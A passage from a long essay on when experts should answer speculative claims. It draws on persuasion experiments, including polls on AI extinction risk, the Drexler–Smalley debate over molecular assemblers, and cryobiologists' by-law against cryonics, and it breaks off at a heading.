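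The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because everyone in them has to hear the false claim first. Whether a reply helps depends on how much it corrects and how many people first hear the claim from it. Suppose 10,000 people have heard a false claim, and each has moved 10 points toward believing it. An expert publishes a reply that halves the movement in everyone who reads it. If only those 10,000 people read it, the damage is halved. If the reply also introduces the claim to 10,000 new people, each of them moves 5 points, and the total damage returns to its original level. With any more new readers than that, the expert would have done better to stay silent. A reply that removed 80 percent of the movement could reach 40,000 new people before it did net harm.

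The fear of spreading a claim by answering it is a good reason not to answer when few people have heard the claim, but a weak one when the claim is already famous. It gave chemists little reason to ignore a popular book such as *Engines of Creation*. It would have been a better reason not to write a newspaper article about an argument that a few hundred people had read online.

### Messages about AI risk

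Experiments on AI messages have mostly tested the effects of advocates' claims, and seldom the added effect of a critic's reply. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

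Headlines about AI catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale. The experiments mainly tested whether such headlines distract people from present harms like bias and misinformation, and found no consistent evidence that they do. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read. Unopposed messages therefore moved people slightly toward the advocates' view, but no version of the experiments included a sceptic's reply.

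The research group AI Impacts came closer to testing that in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal report on four polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered", read one argument for the danger, and then estimated the chance again. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments listed underneath. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept theirs the same. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls.

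In the main poll, which showed 500 people no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A few lines of unanswered criticism seem to have turned this small gain for the advocates into a loss. But AI Impacts compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments, and the way participants entered their answers also affected the results.

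AI Impacts also included, as a control, the argument that AI threatens humanity because it might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, which makes it doubtful that they were judging the arguments at all. In the LessWrong discussion of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a reader objected that it is a compelling argument about music, so participants may have answered the question sensibly. Another complaint there was that "substantially disempowered" could describe outcomes that aren't especially bad.

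The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One commenter on the AI Impacts post plausibly suggested that this was because the argument gave 5 percent as an example of the chance experts put on human extinction, while the median participant had started at 11 percent. Someone who defers to experts would have lowered their estimate. In this case, experts who said the danger deserved attention may have made part of the public less worried.

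*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a shift in the opposite direction among a live audience at Harvard. The speaker was Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. After he spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

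Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. If the speaker was wrong or overstated his case, both the newcomers' estimates and their confidence became less well calibrated.

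The study is weak evidence about the effect of debate because the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and the speaker whose persuasiveness the survey measured was a co-author. Still, it differs from the AI Impacts poll in that the advocate at Harvard could respond to the counterarguments, which went unanswered in the poll. Goldman's novice, who looks for the side that can answer every point, would probably move in opposite directions in these two settings. An expert who raises one objection and leaves may therefore have a very different effect from one who stays for the advocate's response.

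People may also believe a claim without being concerned enough to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The authors, who are campaigners looking for effective messages, suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to unfamiliar dangers. If so, many people would have disregarded the advocates' claims whether or not any expert replied.

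### When nobody knows who is right

In the vaccine experiments, any movement toward vaccination counts as an improvement, which is fair because the science is settled. Nobody could have judged changes in an audience's views on the intelligence explosion that way in 2005. The experiments show that replies persuade people, but whether that brings people closer to the truth depends on how often the experts who reply are right.

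Suppose a listener gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true, and an expert's reply lowers this to 15 percent. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reply cuts the listener's error from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the claim is false, but raises it from 0.49 to about 0.72 if the claim is true. The increase is more than three times the reduction, so such replies improve accuracy on average only if fewer than 22.5 percent of the claims they address are true. Vaccine researchers can be confident that the claims they answer meet this condition, but AI researchers could not be confident of this when answering a new argument outside their daily work.

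Technique replies are a particular worry because they could let a speaker persuade people without finding any fault in an opponent's argument. Schmid and Betsch found that they worked about as well as factual replies, and Betsch recommended them partly because a factual reply requires a speaker to know the science well. That is convenient for vaccines, but an AI researcher who had never read Omohundro could use the same method, telling an audience that the advocates were fearmongering or demanding impossible guarantees of safety. Even for vaccines, it is unclear why technique replies work. The researchers tested whether they worked by making the denier's arguments seem weaker, and found no evidence that they did.

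The timing also differs, since nearly all these studies measured people's views within minutes, while the public heard about AI risk, nanotechnology and cryonics over decades. Schmid and Betsch questioned participants again after a week in one experiment, but didn't analyse the results because dropout was selective. Among those who heard no advocate, intention had fallen on the first day by about 25 points in people who didn't return, compared with 12 in those who did. Among those who heard both kinds of reply, it had fallen by only about 1 point in people who didn't return, compared with 6 in those who did. Comparing only the people who returned would probably have understated how much the reply helped.

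The vaccine studies resemble disputes over speculative technology in one respect. Participants had never heard of dysomeria, just as few people in 1986 had heard of a molecular assembler, so both the subject and the dispute were new to them. But they already had views on vaccines in general, mostly favourable ones, and the expert was defending those views. An expert who answered Drexler or Ettinger would not have had that existing support.

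A better test for these cases would use old technology predictions, some right and some wrong, along with the replies specialists gave at the time. Participants who didn't know the outcomes could read each prediction with a detailed rebuttal, a dismissive joke or no reply, and then estimate how likely it was to come true. Researchers could score these estimates against what happened, as in forecasting tournaments, to see whether the replies made people more accurate as well as more sceptical.

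## The nanotechnology record

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, eventually attacked Drexler's idea of a molecular assembler in a magazine article in 2001 and in an exchange of letters with Drexler in 2003. Less famous critics then examined the idea in much more detail, so readers can compare how hostile and patient criticism each affected the arguments.

### Years with few answers

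Drexler followed *Engines of Creation* (1986) with a technical case in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which became the book *Nanosystems* in 1992. He proposed applying mechanical engineering to chemistry, using computer-controlled arms and conveyors that would press reactive molecules together at chosen points (mechanosynthesis) and build products from the results. The book contained calculations but no experiments, because nobody could yet make the parts.

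Few specialists checked those calculations. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), the physicist Richard Jones wrote that the validity of Drexler's technical work had "largely been left unexamined" in detail. Jones is a critic of Drexler's designs and had no motive to exaggerate the neglect. He described Drexler as a well-trained outsider who had never belonged to any of the relevant scientific communities and whose links to cryonics added to his ambiguous standing.

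Much of the early criticism appeared in magazines. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, recalled that *Scientific American*'s issues on the subject in April 1996 and September 2001 were both extremely critical of molecular manufacturing and sometimes of its promoters. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, answered them with detailed rebuttals on its website. The advocates were publishing point-by-point replies before most of their critics did.

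Fear gave scientists a new reason to speak. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired warning that people might abuse molecular manufacturing and other technologies, such as intelligent machines. Wired was an unlikely place for the warning, having spent most of a decade enthusiastically promoting digital technology, according to *The Invisible Future*, a reply to Joy. The United States was then starting its National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large research programme that Smalley had championed. The Foresight Institute, an opponent of Smalley, says he attacked the assembler because he feared for the programme's funding. But the editors who later printed the letters also reported that he thought talk of dangers threatened public support for the field. Smalley had known of the assembler since reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, ten years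 before his article.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley's article made two objections to the assembler and a separate argument about speed. Bueno quotes the main passages in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*. The "fat fingers" objection is that an arm controlling a chemical reaction has to control every atom near the reaction site, which takes many fingers. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they don't all fit in a space about a nanometre across. The "sticky fingers" objection is that the fingers' atoms will bond to the atom they are carrying, so the arm often can't release it in the right place.

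The argument about speed starts from a single assembler that places a billion atoms a second. An ounce or so of product contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so the assembler would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years, to make it. Smalley concluded that assemblers would have to copy themselves. If each one consists of a billion atoms and copies itself every second, one assembler becomes 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, in a minute. Together they could make 50 kilograms of product a second.

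This arithmetic shows why replication mattered to the plan and why it frightened people, but not that replication is impossible. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Smalley's finger objections concern mechanosynthesis, although he used them to support a claim about self-replicating robots.

### The letters of 2003

Drexler posted an open letter to Smalley on 20 April 2003. Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003) reports that he got no direct response and published a follow-up two months later. Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the open letter and three new ones on 1 December. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the letters by asking whether assemblers are physically possible.

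In the open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, and that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells), "neither have nor need" fingers. He had in fact described his proposal in those terms since 1981. He then suggested that Smalley's reliance on a straw man might lead people to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism, though Jones's account suggests that few chemists had looked for one.

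Smalley began his reply by apologizing for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had got him started in nanotechnology. He read Drexler as conceding that fingers could not place single atoms, and argued that reactive molecules would be even harder to place because each has several atoms to control. He then asked what an assembler would use instead of fingers, and took Drexler's remark about enzymes and ribosomes as the answer. Drexler had mentioned them as examples of things that do precise chemistry without fingers, but Smalley treated them as components of the assembler. He therefore spent part of his letter asking how a tiny robot would store its enzymes and notice when one was damaged, although Drexler had not proposed such a machine.

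In his letter, he also asked Drexler a much better question, which was what kind of chemistry an assembler could use without water. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so an assembler that relied on them could not make anything that is unstable in water, and biology never makes steel, copper or a silicon crystal. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

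Smalley overstated the need for water. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Academy of Sciences review ordered by the United States Congress, notes that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. But Drexler still had to say which reactions would work in a dry machine.

In his answer, Drexler chose the dry machine. His factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together, where ordinary chemistry relies on a solvent and random motion. He made several claims for it:

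- The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing has to hold each one separately.
- Holding reactive molecules apart until they are needed prevents most unwanted reactions.
- Chemical groups fixed near the reaction site can do the work that a solvent or catalyst normally does.
- With well-chosen molecules, each device could carry out about a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

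The point about bonded atoms removes the need for fingers, including the extra ones Smalley had added for larger molecules. Moriarty thinks Smalley raised other important criticisms, but says in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis and that his objections to its physical chemistry were flawed.

Drexler only partly answered the water question. He said what would replace the solvent, but in general terms, and referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the rest. Bueno thinks he avoided the question and retreated from chemistry into mechanics, which seems too harsh. The most specific chemistry in the feature is in a picture caption, which describes a tool that inserts a carbon fragment into a strained double bond, twists by 90 degrees and pulls away, leaving carbon behind. The tool does not come up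 in the letters.

Smalley made his strongest objection in his closing letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but mostly the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through many possible arrangements. Drexler had allowed that if some conditions gave the wrong product, the designer would have to choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that the combinations that work reliably would make "a very, very short list". Drexler had no further letter in which to answer. Neither estimated how long the list was, although what an assembler could build depends on it.

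The rest of the letter is weaker. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea couldn't work, which doesn't follow. He also said that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". He had spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read the 30 best of their several hundred essays. Nearly half of the 30 writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. The 30 best essays aren't a fair sample of what children believe, and children's fears have no bearing on the chemistry.

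Smalley promised children that a monstrous roaming robot would never exist, but Drexler had just disowned that idea. Drexler was partly responsible for the image because he had warned in 1986 that replicating assemblers threatened life on Earth. He also kept replication in his newer plan, which called for factories that could build more factories but were less likely to escape control.

### Why the exchange settled so little

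Bueno, a philosopher of science, attributes the failure to incommensurability, meaning that the two sides lacked shared standards for judging their theories, concepts and methods. Drexler argued as an engineer and considered it enough that a design broke no known physical law. Smalley, as a chemist, wanted effects that somebody could produce and control in a laboratory. On this view, neither could win the argument without assuming his own standards.

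Bueno still leans towards Smalley. Drexler and Smalley both accept that nobody could build an assembler without suitable instruments, so Bueno thinks it fair to demand detectable results before calling one possible. But someone without the instruments to build a device may still be able to judge whether it could exist. *A Matter of Size* compares Drexler's work with that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who analysed space travel by rocket in 1903, long before anyone could attempt it.

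*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) places more of the responsibility on the magazine. Kaplan and Radin call publications like Chemical & Engineering News "para-scientific" media because these publications have close ties to scientific journals but also seek other readers. Drexler and Smalley both used the magazine for boundary work, which Muehlhauser also found in cryobiologists' treatment of cryonics. According to Kaplan and Radin, the magazine in turn used the two men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research. The question it printed above the letters fits this account, since it invited a yes or a no. Asking which materials an assembler could handle, and how reliably, would have left room for positions in between.

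Their analysis explains why the dispute took the form it did, but it does not establish whether the chemistry works. Smalley had introduced the "fingers" argument two years earlier, so the magazine was not responsible for it.

There is little sign that the letters changed many minds. In *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a journalist who covered the field judged that Smalley had won in the public arena while Drexler had always been ahead in the popular one, and complained that the government had already dismissed molecular manufacturing as impossible. On the day the letters appeared, Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that Smalley's denials would backfire. But the philosopher Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, found the controversy useful because it exposed each side's assumptions. She noted that both camps took inspiration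 from living things and described them as machines.

### Critics who argued about particular reactions

A different kind of criticism began a year later on Jones's blog. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves single atoms and molecules with microscopes, wrote a critique of a specific scheme by Robert Freitas for building diamond structures by mechanosynthesis. The post that carried it, *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, complained that advocates tended to switch methods whenever someone faulted one, but praised Freitas and Merkle for proposing something definite enough to criticise. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, replied to Moriarty, and their correspondence ran to 56 pages.

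A better version of the fat fingers problem came up in the comments on the post that released the letters, also called *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* A reader asked about a reaction in *Nanosystems* in which two tools have to reach almost the same spot at once, one from above and one from the side. Moriarty answered that even a tip with a radius of one nanometre would get in the way. The reader objected that Drexler was describing a mature technology, so the shape of present-day tips proved nothing, and that a good criticism would have to show that no tool thin enough could also be strong and stable. They didn't settle the matter, but they were at least arguing about a reaction that Drexler had proposed.

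Moriarty also criticized Drexler's reply to Smalley. Drexler had said that he did not propose to manipulate individual atoms, but many of the reactions he proposed end with a single atom moving from one place to another. Moriarty thought Drexler should have said only that a computer would not position the atoms one by one.

The correspondence ended without agreement. Moriarty said that it had made him a firmer critic of Drexler's vision, but he and Freitas agreed to go on discussing experiments in private, as collaborators, and to submit any important results to a journal. Only about 130 people had downloaded the letters when Jones commented on them, so this careful criticism can have had almost no direct effect on public opinion.

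In August 2005 advocates and critics met in Nottingham, before an audience that included many British surface scientists. Scott and Jones (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, give the transcript. Jones accepted that living cells prove that tiny machines are possible, which had been one of Drexler's starting points. He denied that they prove Drexler's kind of machine possible. A pump or a gearbox obeys Newton's law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. For a protein in water, mass hardly matters and the balance of forces is closer to

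F = γv + ξ(t),

where γ is friction, v is speed and ξ(t) is the random battering from surrounding molecules. Drexler wanted stiff materials like diamond to resist the battering. Biology uses it: collisions with water make a muscle protein change shape, and the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel converts energy with more than 95 percent efficiency.

John Storrs Hall, who worked on simulations of such machines, drew the opposite conclusion from the same enzyme. He said that cats don't have wheels and fish don't have propellers, but nature does use shafts, motors and propellers at the molecular scale. He argued that this scale may therefore suit mechanical engineering especially well.

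The sharpest disagreement was over evidence. David Forrest, another advocate, cited a 1999 Cornell experiment in which researchers picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with a microscope tip and bonded it to an iron atom. Moriarty replied that an electric current had driven that reaction, at 13 degrees above absolute zero. Nobody had yet carried out the most basic step in Drexler's scheme, pulling a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface mechanically. Moriarty therefore objected to the advocates' claim that they had met no "showstoppers". Hall said that only proof that something couldn't be done counted as a showstopper, not a lack of proof that it could. Peter Feibelman, an audience member, answered that the problem was the absence of "showstarters".

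In person, the advocates conceded more than Drexler had in print. Hall agreed that most existing models of the forces between atoms gave poor results for these machines, and said he wouldn't trust his life to his own until experiments had confirmed it. Forrest said he cringed when people brushed the problems aside. On the other side, Moriarty wrote in his introduction to the transcript that the core of Drexler's scheme, computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms or molecules, was "demonstrably valid". He thought *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for each material, the equivalent of a computer's machine language, and called for a programme of experiments to develop it. He also rejected the claim that assemblers could build virtually anything. Like Smalley, he thought only a few materials were likely to work, but he gave reasons and proposed a way to test this.

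The Nottingham case makes Bueno's diagnosis look less convincing. Engineers and surface scientists there disagreed about the odds, but they agreed that the hydrogen experiment was worth doing and that its result would matter.

### What the neglect had hidden

A few months later Jones listed the problems he thought most serious in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Many critics, he wrote, considered the proposals so obviously flawed that serious arguments against them weren't worth the time, while advocates met any criticism by saying that nobody had found an error in *Nanosystems*. He gave a research question for each problem:

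- Small diamond parts may rearrange their surfaces into something like graphite.
- Heat makes parts flex, perhaps too much for close-fitting machinery.
- Friction may heat the machines enough to damage them.
- Drexler had only outlined the design of the electric motor.
- The machines need a near-perfect vacuum, but also have to take in raw materials and deliver products.
- Nobody had a concrete plan for getting from present methods to the finished technology.

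Jones reported a definite error in Drexler's estimates of friction. Where direct comparison was possible, they were much lower than the results of computer simulations. The simulations Jones cited came from a paper published in 1992, the same year as *Nanosystems*, so a specialist could have pointed out the error thirteen years earlier. This shows that "no errors have been found" was a weak argument that had lasted because few people were looking, though it doesn't prove that the machines would fail.

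All of the objections on Jones's list rely on standard physics. They concern what particular structures would do, which can't be known from general laws without a calculation or an experiment. They therefore count against another of the advocates' arguments, the suggestion in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* that, because Drexler relied on standard physics, anyone who says nanomachines cannot work must be inventing new physics.

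Jones told his readers that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would give $2 million for preliminary studies. One supporter of the technology said advocates should rejoice in criticism like Jones's list, and wondered why the main advocacy groups hadn't linked to it. But some advocates declined to engage with his detailed rebuttal. One thought there was no point in debating Jones and that advocates would do better to court potential funders.

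### The official review

Drexler had twice asked in his letters for an independent scientific review. Two days after the magazine published them, a new law required the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to study whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and also chose to consider Drexler's broader proposal.

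*A Matter of Size* found the proposal hard to evaluate because many of its key ideas had not been demonstrated. It accepted that the arguments use established scientific knowledge, but placed the work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering. To make large objects, the machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the machines would achieve, and it recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments.

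If each step in making a product fails with probability e and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of completing N steps perfectly is (1 − e)ᴺ. Over a million steps, an error rate of one in ten million leaves about 90 percent of products perfect, while a rate of one in a hundred thousand leaves only about one in 22,000. Drexler expected his reactions to be as reliable as digital switches, whereas Moriarty had cited a simulation with a success rate of 20 percent. Error correction would relax the requirement, but only experiments could narrow such a wide gap between the two estimates.

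The National Academies review supported neither Smalley's claim of impossibility nor Drexler's confidence that the principles were sound. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the review as a call for experiments. That is fair, but the committee also said that the existing arguments did not amount to a research plan.

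### Progress in the laboratory

Moriarty later won funding and attempted the experiments himself. When IEEE Spectrum reported on them, the diamond work was going badly and the silicon work somewhat better. He remained sceptical about building large objects from arbitrary materials, but hoped that by 2040 people could tell a computer to build a nanostructure and leave the details to it. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), Jones was more optimistic about "soft" routes, such as structures made from DNA, than about rigid machines.

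The 2006 review described what has become the most practical method of atomically precise fabrication. Researchers cover a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a current from a microscope tip, and let other atoms settle in the gaps. Australian scientists had by then used the method to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon, and have since used it to build small experimental quantum processors. It is slow, works with very few materials, and uses electricity instead of the mechanical force Drexler proposed.

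As of December 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler or a desktop nanofactory. Kurzweil predicted in 2003 that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, a decade with about three years left. Drexler's outer date of 2036 is ten years away. Smalley said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". Because his forecast has no end date, nobody can ever score it as correct.

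## The cryonics record

Chemists mostly ignored Drexler's proposal, but cryobiologists wrote their objection to cryonics into the rules of their professional society. They did not publish a technical argument to support it. A prospective customer who looked for one in 2010 found so little that his opinion of cryonics improved.

### The by-law

The Society for Cryobiology's rule took effect on 15 September 1982. It allowed the governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse, suspend or expel anyone who promoted a practice they judged incompatible with the society's ethical and scientific standards. The rule gave one example, "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". The same wording appears in the society's *Bylaws* (1995).

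Most of the other evidence comes from cryonicists. In *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, Crowley reproduced the board's drafts and the results of the members' vote from the website of Alcor, the cryonics company, and found no other source for them. According to Alcor's website, 92 percent of voters approved the new by-laws and 93 percent approved a policy statement on cryonics. Turnout was 46 percent of about 395 members, so about 15 people voted against the by-laws.

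In the policy statement, the board wrote that nobody yet knew how to revive a frozen mammal, that only patient research could show how, and that storing a body in the meantime was an act of faith. In an earlier draft, which cryonicists attribute to the society's president, Harold Meryman, the board called the prospects of reviving people frozen by current methods "nil". In his version, the cryobiologist David Pegg called them "infinitesimally low", given what scientists knew about freezing injury and the lack of experimental support. In another draft, the board declined to discuss how remote the possibility of revival was.

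The final statement gave no odds. All the drafts had also mentioned fraud, and Crowley says the board toned the text down because the cryonicist Mike Darwin had threatened to sue. If the board dropped its estimate for the same reason, cryonicists helped to suppress the kind of judgement they later wanted critics to defend. But even the drafts don't explain which step of Ettinger's argument fails. They cite severe damage that nobody could reverse, which cryonicists had conceded since the 1960s.

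Peter Mazur, a director of the society, gave further reasons in a letter to its lawyer in about 1986, which Darwin printed. Mazur feared that any association with "body-freezers" would damage a legitimate field and the careers of people in it, and that good members might leave. He also disliked the press attention and the fees cryonicists charged. He said their approach had no scientific validity, but he was most troubled by applicants whose scientific work was adequate. This fits the prediction that experts who explain their silence will mention reputation more often than a flaw in the claim.

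The society also kept some of the cryonicists' research out of its journal. According to minutes Darwin quotes, the board voted in 1985, by ten votes with one abstention, not to publish two of their abstracts because publication "would be detrimental" to the society. Darwin says the work was about cooling dogs and had nothing to do with cryonics. A later vice-president of the society said on television that peer reviewers had rejected the work, but the only reason in the quoted minutes is harm to the society.

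The by-law penalized promoting cryonics, not criticizing it, so it can't explain why cryobiologists published no detailed critique. It may explain why any sympathetic cryobiologists kept quiet. Darwin describes an unnamed researcher whose supervisor threatened in 1981 to dismiss him over his cryonics membership. The lopsided postal vote suggests that most members who voted really did reject cryonics, so this looks more like ordinary agreement than pluralistic ignorance, though more than half the members didn't vote.

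In 1980 one cryobiologist, Maxim Persidsky, did describe a specific mechanism in a letter to California's funeral board. He wrote that soon after death, small sacs of enzymes called lysosomes burst and digest the structures a cell needs to live. Darwin and his colleagues saw the letter only about ten years later, after a freedom-of-information request. Darwin then cited a 1972 study of poisoned liver cells in which most lysosomes were still intact after four hours. Results from liver cells in a dish may not apply to a human brain, but Persidsky's argument was weak as it stood, and nobody could correct it while the letter was in a government file.

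The society removed the clause about freezing the dead in December 2017. R. Michael Perry set the old and new versions side by side in Alcor's magazine Cryonics (2018). The governors kept their general power to exclude people who misrepresent cryobiology, which they could in principle still use against a cryonicist. In a September 2018 position statement, the society called preserving a body after death "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and said it was outside the society's purview. "Speculation or hope" is milder than "faith", but the statement still contains no argument about whether future repair is possible.

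### How the hostility began

In his study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser attributed part of the hostility to the advocates' early publicity and their disparagement of scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists resented that an idea with no compelling evidence got more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money.

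Mazur's complaint about the press fits this account, but the timing in Darwin's history fits it less well. Ettinger's book reached the public in 1964. Four years later Arthur Rowe, who later repeated the joke about hamburger and cows, was still advising cryonicists by telephone on how to freeze a patient, and he wished Ettinger "continued success". Other cryobiologists took research money from cryonicists or sat on their scientific advisory council as late as March 1969. So publicity alone had not turned them all against cryonics. Darwin says that colleagues then pressed the advisers to resign, and that cryonicists answered criticism mildly until the mid-1970s. He had good reason to tell it that way, since he called himself one of the "generals" in a war. His article calls cryobiology drab and overspecialized, though he wrote that nine years after the by-law.

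The Chatsworth scandal may have mattered more. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) describes the discovery in 1979 of nine abandoned, thawed and decomposed bodies in a cryonics society's crypt at Chatsworth, California. The board's drafts don't mention the scandal, but it gave cryobiologists a reason to avoid being associated with cryonics, whether or not future repair was possible. It also makes their talk of fraud easier to understand.

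These explanations make it harder to treat the experts' silence as the original cause of the bad relations, though they don't excuse the experts from answering the argument. Muehlhauser's list of hostile acts by cryobiologists comes from a history written by a cryonicist, so it doesn't independently confirm Darwin's account.

Experts can also lose authority over a subject by neglecting it. Muehlhauser's contrasting case is American bioethics. Until the 1960s, doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors regarded as a distraction from treating patients. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions full time, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders. When courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and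 1980s, these outsiders were ready to give it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent required one in medical ethics or bioethics, and the outsiders had written the textbook.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, supports this explanation by pointing to Europe, where medical societies kept making authoritative statements about ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. Muehlhauser warns that his summary might be substantially wrong. If it is right, silence from experts can leave a subject to outsiders who become experts themselves, rather than to cranks. But bioethicists had advantages that cryonicists lacked. Judges and hospitals had to decide bioethical questions right away, and no laboratory result could show that the bioethicists' work was futile. Nobody had to rule on whether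 medicine could one day repair a frozen brain, so no outside group of experts formed to study it.

### Crowley's search

Paul Crowley found cryonics plausible but knew he couldn't judge the biology. Before paying £25 a month towards it, he wanted to read a critic who rebutted the advocates' actual claims, as some bloggers do with climate change denial. He reports in *A survey of anti-cryonics writing* that he searched Google, the medical database PubMed and Google Scholar, and asked for leads on social media and the forum LessWrong. The scholarly databases turned up only articles in favour, apart from a 1981 piece in the BMJ that seemed meant as humour.

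He also wrote to people who had criticized cryonics or who knew the relevant science. The results are in the survey and in a follow-up, *More on anti-cryonics writing* (Crowley, 2010).

| Whom Crowley wrote to | Reply |
|---|---|
| Michael Shermer, science writer | Recommended three authors, two of them cryonics advocates and one who thought it technically feasible |
| Peter Dayan, neuroscientist | Stressed how little anyone knows about memory, but knew of no technical critique |
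| John Bischof, quoted in the press against cryonics | Said the point was whether tissue is dead or alive when frozen, and that he could not clarify it further |
| Stephen Barrett of the website QuackWatch | Declined to take part |
| David Pegg, Steve Jones, Barry Fuller, John Baust and John Critser | None reported |

The critiques Crowley did find mostly repeated one argument. In *Nano Nonsense and Cryonics*, a column for Scientific American, Shermer (2001) invited readers to thaw a can of frozen strawberries. Water inside the cells expands as it freezes and bursts them, so the fruit turns to mush. Shermer said the same would happen to a frozen brain. QuackWatch quoted the passage, and the Skeptic's Dictionary also referred to a mushy brain.

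Ben Best, who ran a cryonics company, replied that the argument gets the freezing wrong. In slow freezing, ice forms mainly between the cells. The remaining water there becomes saltier and draws water out of the cells. The cells shrink, and the ice and salt then damage their membranes. By 2001 cryonics companies were also trying to avoid ice through vitrification, in which a strong antifreeze lets tissue harden like glass.

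But the argument would have failed even with the biology corrected, because Ettinger's proposal relied on later repair. Repair depends on whether enough structure survives to show how the brain was arranged before the damage. Advocates call the loss of that information "information-theoretic death". A critic could argue that freezing causes this loss, for example by showing that many different healthy brains would leave the same debris. The strawberries show only that thawing without repair fails, so Shermer attacked a straw man, much as Smalley did with his "fingers" argument. Crowley says Shermer accepted that the passage was misleading. When Crowley pointed this out to QuackWatch, Barrett asked Crowley to stop pestering him.

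The most detailed critique Crowley could find was an essay by "Invisible Flan", which cited sources without listing them. Invisible Flan later explained in a comment that the essay had been a high school assignment.

Crowley had missed at least one exchange with an expert. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer and cryonics advocate, told Crowley that he had asked Pegg to review an early version of *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), a paper on whether known physics and chemistry would allow the repair of frozen tissue. Their correspondence had appeared in Cryonics magazine in 1993, where outsiders were unlikely to see it, so the public could think experts had said nothing even when one had responded.

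### What Crowley inferred

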